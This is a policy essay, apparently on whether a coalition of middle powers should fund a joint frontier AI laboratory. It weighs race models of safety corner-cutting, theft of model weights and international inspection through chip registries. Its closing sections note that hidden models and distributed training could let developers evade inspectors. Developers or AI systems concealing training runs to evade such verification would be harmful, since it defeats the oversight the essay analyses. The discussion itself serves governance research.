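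Followers can already choose between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so monopoly is an odd word for this market. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), an article in the Minnesota Law Review, calls the industry highly innovative despite having few companies, and warns that breaking up market power could raise prices and lower quality in the long run. But all three companies have to obey the US government, so followers can't choose among them to get a supplier under a different government. Chinese open-weight models offer that choice, though many security agencies would refuse to use them.

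Coercion is the hardest to resist, and a frontier model would not be enough. Even a country with the best AI in the world could give way because it needed American chips or troops.

### The fast-follower dilemma

Leicht objects that fast followers are too weak if Washington withholds the best models and unnecessary if it sells them, because allies could then import AI and spend the savings on putting it to use.

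A lockdown would also stop outside developers from using the best models to find out what is possible. Leicht accepts that a fast follower would have some advantages, because it would slightly weaken American companies' leverage and let firms build specialised models from private data without sharing their methods. He would encourage such developers through ordinary economic policy but not build a multinational project around them.

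The dilemma is overstated when a model's value rises gradually with its quality. Suppose a hospital could get benefits worth 100 a year from the leader's model, or 70 from an open-weight model that costs 10 to run. The leader can then charge at most 40, because at any higher price the hospital would do better to switch. With no alternative, the limit would be 100.

The open-weight model also weakens any threat by the leader to cut the hospital off. If the leader charges 20, the hospital gains 80 from the contract. Losing the contract would leave the hospital 80 worse off if it had no alternative, but only 20 worse off if it could switch to the open-weight model.

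A joint model worth 85, with the same running cost, would lower the maximum price from 40 to 25 and the damage from a cut-off from 20 to 5. These gains are smaller than the ones the open-weight model provides for free.

Leicht's argument is stronger for contests, where second place may be worth very little. A government whose AI finds software flaws six months late could lose to an attacker who needs only one flaw. His argument is also fairly strong if allies still get models but get them late, as ENISA did with Mythos 5. If the delay were usually about three months, a joint model five months behind would be worse than the models allies could buy, and would be useful only as insurance against losing access completely.

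How well a lockdown would work is uncertain. Lawfare notes that knowledge is hard to contain and that progress by AI leaders has often helped competitors catch up. June's partial controls also fell between Leicht's two extremes.

### Chips are useful either way

Followers need computing power to run models even if they never train one. An open-weight model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token needs 10¹¹ operations per token, at two operations per parameter. If an H100 performs 10¹⁴ operations per second while serving users, a quarter of its usual speed in training, it can process 1,000 tokens per second.

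On these assumptions, the seven follower clusters could handle about 9 trillion tokens a day. That would give 10 million doctors, teachers and officials more than 900,000 tokens each per day, which is plenty for answering questions, although a busy coding agent can use more. A million H100-equivalents would cost around $38 billion at the price in Leicht's budget, less than a tenth of his total.

These data centres would be useful in both of Leicht's scenarios, because they could run American models if Washington shared them and the best open-weight model if it didn't. The dilemma is therefore a good argument against a half-funded developer but not against shared computing power.

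Brookings proposes something between the two, which it calls modular sovereignty. Members would pool what needs scale, such as major training runs, data centres and testing, while each country kept control of its own applications. This is meant to give countries enough choice and bargaining power that no single dependency forces them into political submission. Members would keep using American suppliers, and would adapt foreign open-weight models wherever that was cheap and secure.

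The followers would concentrate on hospitals, electricity grids, railways, ports and other places where it matters who operates a system and under which country's law. For these customers, reliability and control can matter more than having a slightly better model. Brookings would start with Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that is building models for robots and industry. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which it would still need American permission to buy. Those chips equal about 200,000 H100s by EuroHPC's conversion, nearly twice what the seven follower clusters have.

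Brookings expects even this more modest plan to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, including spending on energy, chip production and deployment, and admits that the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. But members could build it in stages and get something useful from each, while Leicht's project has to reach the frontier before it achieves its main purpose.

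### What else could followers do with the same resources?

**Access agreements** cost the least. *IAEA Solution* (2022) analyses a mathematical model in which states compete for a powerful technology whose dangers could affect everyone. Under some conditions, the leader chooses to share discoveries with countries that are behind to give them less reason to join the race. This can work even when no state can verify that the others are keeping the agreement.

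A coalition's ability to build a rival might therefore be more useful in negotiations than the rival itself. But Washington would have to take the possibility seriously, and a gigafactory programme that has not yet chosen a builder is not much of a threat. Any deal could also be hard to enforce. Leicht doubts that economic interests can reliably bind an administration that cut off its allies as a side effect of a domestic decision. Countries can reduce that risk by offering something valuable in return. Chatham House gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in the American Stargate data centre project, which it says aligned itself with the United States from a position of strength.

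Followers already have **supply-chain leverage**, but it is hard to use more than once. Leicht would have them threaten to withhold chipmaking supplies to protect the joint project. Brookings thinks such threats would invite the confrontation followers want to avoid. It would instead make the mutual dependence more visible without using it as a weapon. The experts who advised the AI Office recommended that the EU first assess its leverage, including its market size, regulations and industry.

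**Adoption** could draw on money that governments already spend. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Committing 1% of that to AI systems that meet shared requirements would provide €20 billion a year, twice the total public money planned for the gigafactories over several years. Suppliers could borrow against firm orders, much as Airbus benefited from its first airline customers. Trade rules limit how far governments can favour their own suppliers, although security exceptions leave some room, according to Brookings.

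Successful adoption could make dependence worse. Once hospitals and ministries have stored their data in an American company's system and trained their staff to use it, switching becomes expensive. Governments could require systems that let them replace the model, but they would have to do so before signing the contracts.

**Verifying agreements between the great powers** could be another role for a group of other countries. American and Chinese officials might not trust each other's inspectors, but the group could supply testers, secure facilities and experts acceptable to both. This would fit the advice in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) that middle powers seek influence through trusted partnerships based on complementary strengths instead of pursuing independence.

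*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that individual middle powers can't write treaties that bind the leading laboratories, but can build the machinery such treaties would need. Much of that machinery is still missing. Only 22% of the provisions examined are in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the evaluation bodies has the power to act on its findings.

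### Would more strong developers be safer?

A company or government with AI far ahead of everyone else's might use it against foreign rivals or opponents at home. The best safety argument for a joint developer is that it would make this harder, because it would operate under different governments and courts. Its staff would also understand how to build such systems, so they could examine the leader's safety claims.

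This benefit depends on the second developer being strong enough to matter, and its owners' power would need limits too. Leicht's laboratory would give a small group of founders and governments control of a technology that he thinks could make its owners as powerful as nations. Public ownership would not stop a member government from using the model against its own citizens.

A balance of power does not guarantee peace either. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 43 sessions of a game in which players represent governments and AI companies. Several teams often developed extremely powerful AI at about the same time, so no single team dominated. But the players usually split into national blocs, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The evidence comes from three facilitators'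 judgements about a simulation, but it is a reason not to assume that a close race would be stable.

### Racing to the precipice

The case against another developer is that each one may cut its safety margins for fear of losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, made this argument precise in a short mathematical paper, which later appeared in a journal in 2016. Their race works as follows:

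1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI.
4. The AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

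Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if it would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

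s = μ / (e × n)

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, or zero if the formula gives a safety level of 1 or more. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, teams in a two-team race take every precaution, while those in a three-team race choose a safety level of two thirds.

Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster for the same values of μ and *e*.

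| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, and so does more information. A team that knows the race is close has a strong reason to take risks with safety, while a team that doesn't know where it stands has to compromise between safety and speed.

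Both results have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. When enmity is low, knowing everyone's capability can also be safer than knowing only one's own. *Information Hazards in AI Races* adds that public information is the more dangerous kind only in a highly decisive race, where a slight lead nearly settles the outcome. In other races, teams may discover that they are far apart and compete less.

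### What the race implies for a coalition

A joint project's effect on the number of competing teams depends on who is in it. Belfield's partnership would reduce the number, because it would eventually absorb the leading companies. A coalition that excluded the United States would probably add a team. It might buy Mistral and Cohere, but that would not remove a serious competitor, because neither is close enough to the frontier.

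When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second-place team. A coalition in fourth place, five months behind, would not change that lead. So a project that stayed well behind would do little either to worsen the race or to restrain the leader through competition. Its effect on safety would matter more as it came closer to succeeding.

Better relations between teams could offset the risk added by an extra team. In the version of the model without information, risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so four teams with an enmity of 0.75 are as safe as three with an enmity of 1. A coalition that shared safety research and kept talking to Washington would therefore be less dangerous than one that presented itself as an enemy.

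The percentages come from a simplified model, so they are not forecasts. In the model, all teams draw their capability from the same range, each chooses its safety level once, and the first AI built determines the outcome. Real developers release a series of AI models and can become more careful after an accident.

### Newer models of the race

Economists returned to the subject in 2026, and most of their results also suggest that an extra competitor would add risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects the arrival of very powerful AI to leave it worse off. A firm that stayed out would give up its chance of winning and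 still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by a competitor.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated how fast competing laboratories would go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The laboratories compete for a commercial prize but share the damage from a catastrophe.

| Laboratories | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
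|---|---|---|
| Two | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule on research | 69 months | 6% |

A laboratory in Gan's race accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard (roughly, the expected number of catastrophes) by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here *N* is the number of laboratories and *r* is the monthly loss from waiting. The number κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the laboratories' total value. For three laboratories, the threshold is 0.0825, of which 0.075 comes from competition for the prize. Under a common rule, the threshold is *r*, or 0.0025, because no laboratory gains a head start and the laboratories count all of the danger instead of each counting a third.

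Gan took the 75% figure for three laboratories from an illustrative scenario, so the direction of the results is more informative than their size. The main calculation also assumes that adding laboratories does not change the total danger at a given speed. If each laboratory adds its own danger, the laboratories may slow down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

Extra competition is not always the problem. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may also enter too late, because they prefer to learn from their competitors' experiments. A cautious fast follower could be fairly safe if it waited in this way, since it could see which of the leader's methods went wrong. But the paper also finds that a race to the bottom becomes more likely when firms use similar technology. A coalition's budget would encourage it to start from the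 same open-weight model as everyone else, which would reduce the safety advantage of following.

### Could a public project put safety first?

A publicly funded laboratory might develop AI more cautiously than a company would, because it would have no shareholders to satisfy and, as Leicht notes, less need to attract consumers with addictive products or to replace workers quickly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry" can sometimes improve the outcome. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a safety-first public project could also make private competitors more careful. Competitors have less reason to hurry when a developer convincingly commits to moving slowly.

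Gan is less optimistic about one laboratory's restraint. In an equal race among *N* laboratories, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times each laboratory's other value. This threshold is three times that value for three laboratories and eight times for four. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up. Even when they slow down, one laboratory's slowdown is much less effective than a rule that binds everyone.

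A coalition formed to catch up may be the least likely to stay cautious. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in an experimental game chose unsafe development more often when their opponent had done so or when they had fallen behind. This result may not apply to governments, but ministers who had spent hundreds of billions on a laboratory would find it hard to explain a six-month pause.

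Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, give a more hopeful account of followers. They study two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, compared with a maximum speed of 1 for the firms, and disaster becomes possible when AI capability gets ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, while its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard λ, a measure of how dangerous racing is:

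- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, a safe pace can last but permanent racing can't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. In the safe arrangement, the follower still races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. Once the follower catches up, both advance only as fast as safety does. The follower has a reason to hurry, because waiting becomes less attractive to the leader the longer the follower takes.

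A coalition could therefore start by racing to catch up and later help slow frontier AI development. This requires a leader willing to give up its head start and an understanding that both sides will then slow down. The US government seems unlikely to wait for a foreign laboratory to catch up, but it might be more willing if the coalition promised in advance to stop at the leader's level and accept the same limits.

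### More partners, more leaks

A multinational project would also give thieves more targets. In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, the theft of model parameters or research secrets was among the most common events. Belfield reports that no leading company at the time met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. That level requires reliably stopping criminal gangs and disloyal employees, which is easier than stopping a state's best hackers.

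If each site with a complete copy of the model had a 5% chance of having it stolen in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft across five sites would be 23%. A theft would add little danger if the model was no better than those available for free, but a stolen frontier model could give criminals or a hostile government capabilities they had no other way to get.

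*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. The same article describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which several developers each judge whether something is safe and the least cautious one can decide for everybody. A joint project with one decision-making body would avoid this among its own members, but it would still be one more developer making that judgement, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers.

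In Gan's calculations, if every laboratory shared its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace a common rule would set. A coalition that published its work while its competitors kept theirs secret would not have this effect. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published research. And once a dangerous model is public, its developer can't recall it.

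### Inspect the laboratories or build another one?

Critics of a "CERN for AI" often prefer an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. They argue that the world has plenty of AI research but lacks the means to make developers respect limits. A joint laboratory that can't catch up with the leading developer would do little to enforce such limits. Merging all the leading companies would help a lot, but is unlikely to happen. The critics want governments to agree first on what AI developers must not do, then create a body to verify compliance.

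The modelling supports them in some respects. Gan finds that a common rule reduces risk far more than one laboratory's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh show why verification helps. If a developer can hide a new model before deploying it, it can build up a lead before its rival responds. When the hazard is moderate, developers can then keep to a safe pace only if the hidden period is short enough. Inspectors who could see models inside the companies would shorten that period, while another secretive developer would add to the number they had to watch.

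Inspection would be cheap by comparison too. The IAEA's regular budget is roughly €400 million a year, about what Leicht's project would spend in a day and a half. Inspection also has some support. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all called for international oversight, and by September several leading executives supported slowing frontier AI development. That month six American AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. But the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's calculations it doesn't slow the race.

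The agency would have little power over the United States, the country it most needs to inspect. The IAEA could not stop a determined nuclear power, and followers could not force Washington to open Anthropic's data centres. An agency would also not resolve the followers' original complaint, because the United States could still refuse to sell them a model even if the agency had confirmed it was safe.

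Belfield proposes both an international agency and a joint project, linked through the supply of chips. Governments would first regulate their own developers, requiring risk assessments before large training runs and audits of data centres. The agency would check that each country's rules worked and help members share the benefits of AI. Only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. The joint project, an American-led partnership, would then carry out frontier training under tight security.

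Chips make checking for secret training runs more practical than it sounds. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods that Belfield examined has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A registry could track individual chips, and inspectors could send coded challenges to a random sample. A chip that failed to respond in time might be being used for a secret training run.

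This combination addresses both safety and access, but it has two problems for a coalition of followers. First, Belfield expects it to take years or even decades, while the gap at the frontier changes within months. Second, tying chips to good behaviour would strengthen the United States, whose companies design them, unless it accepted the agency's judgement even when it disagreed. Without that commitment, a follower could be certified and still get no chips.

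Pooling could also make inspection harder. Belfield assumes that frontier training needs enormous, visible concentrations of chips, and he says the case for his scheme would weaken if developers could train models on scattered machines, which is what the low-communication methods are meant to allow. A coalition that proved these methods worked at large scale would show others how to hide a training run among many ordinary data centres. It could limit the damage by registering its own chips and letting outside inspectors see its training runs from the start, which would also give it a working verification system to offer Washington and Beijing.
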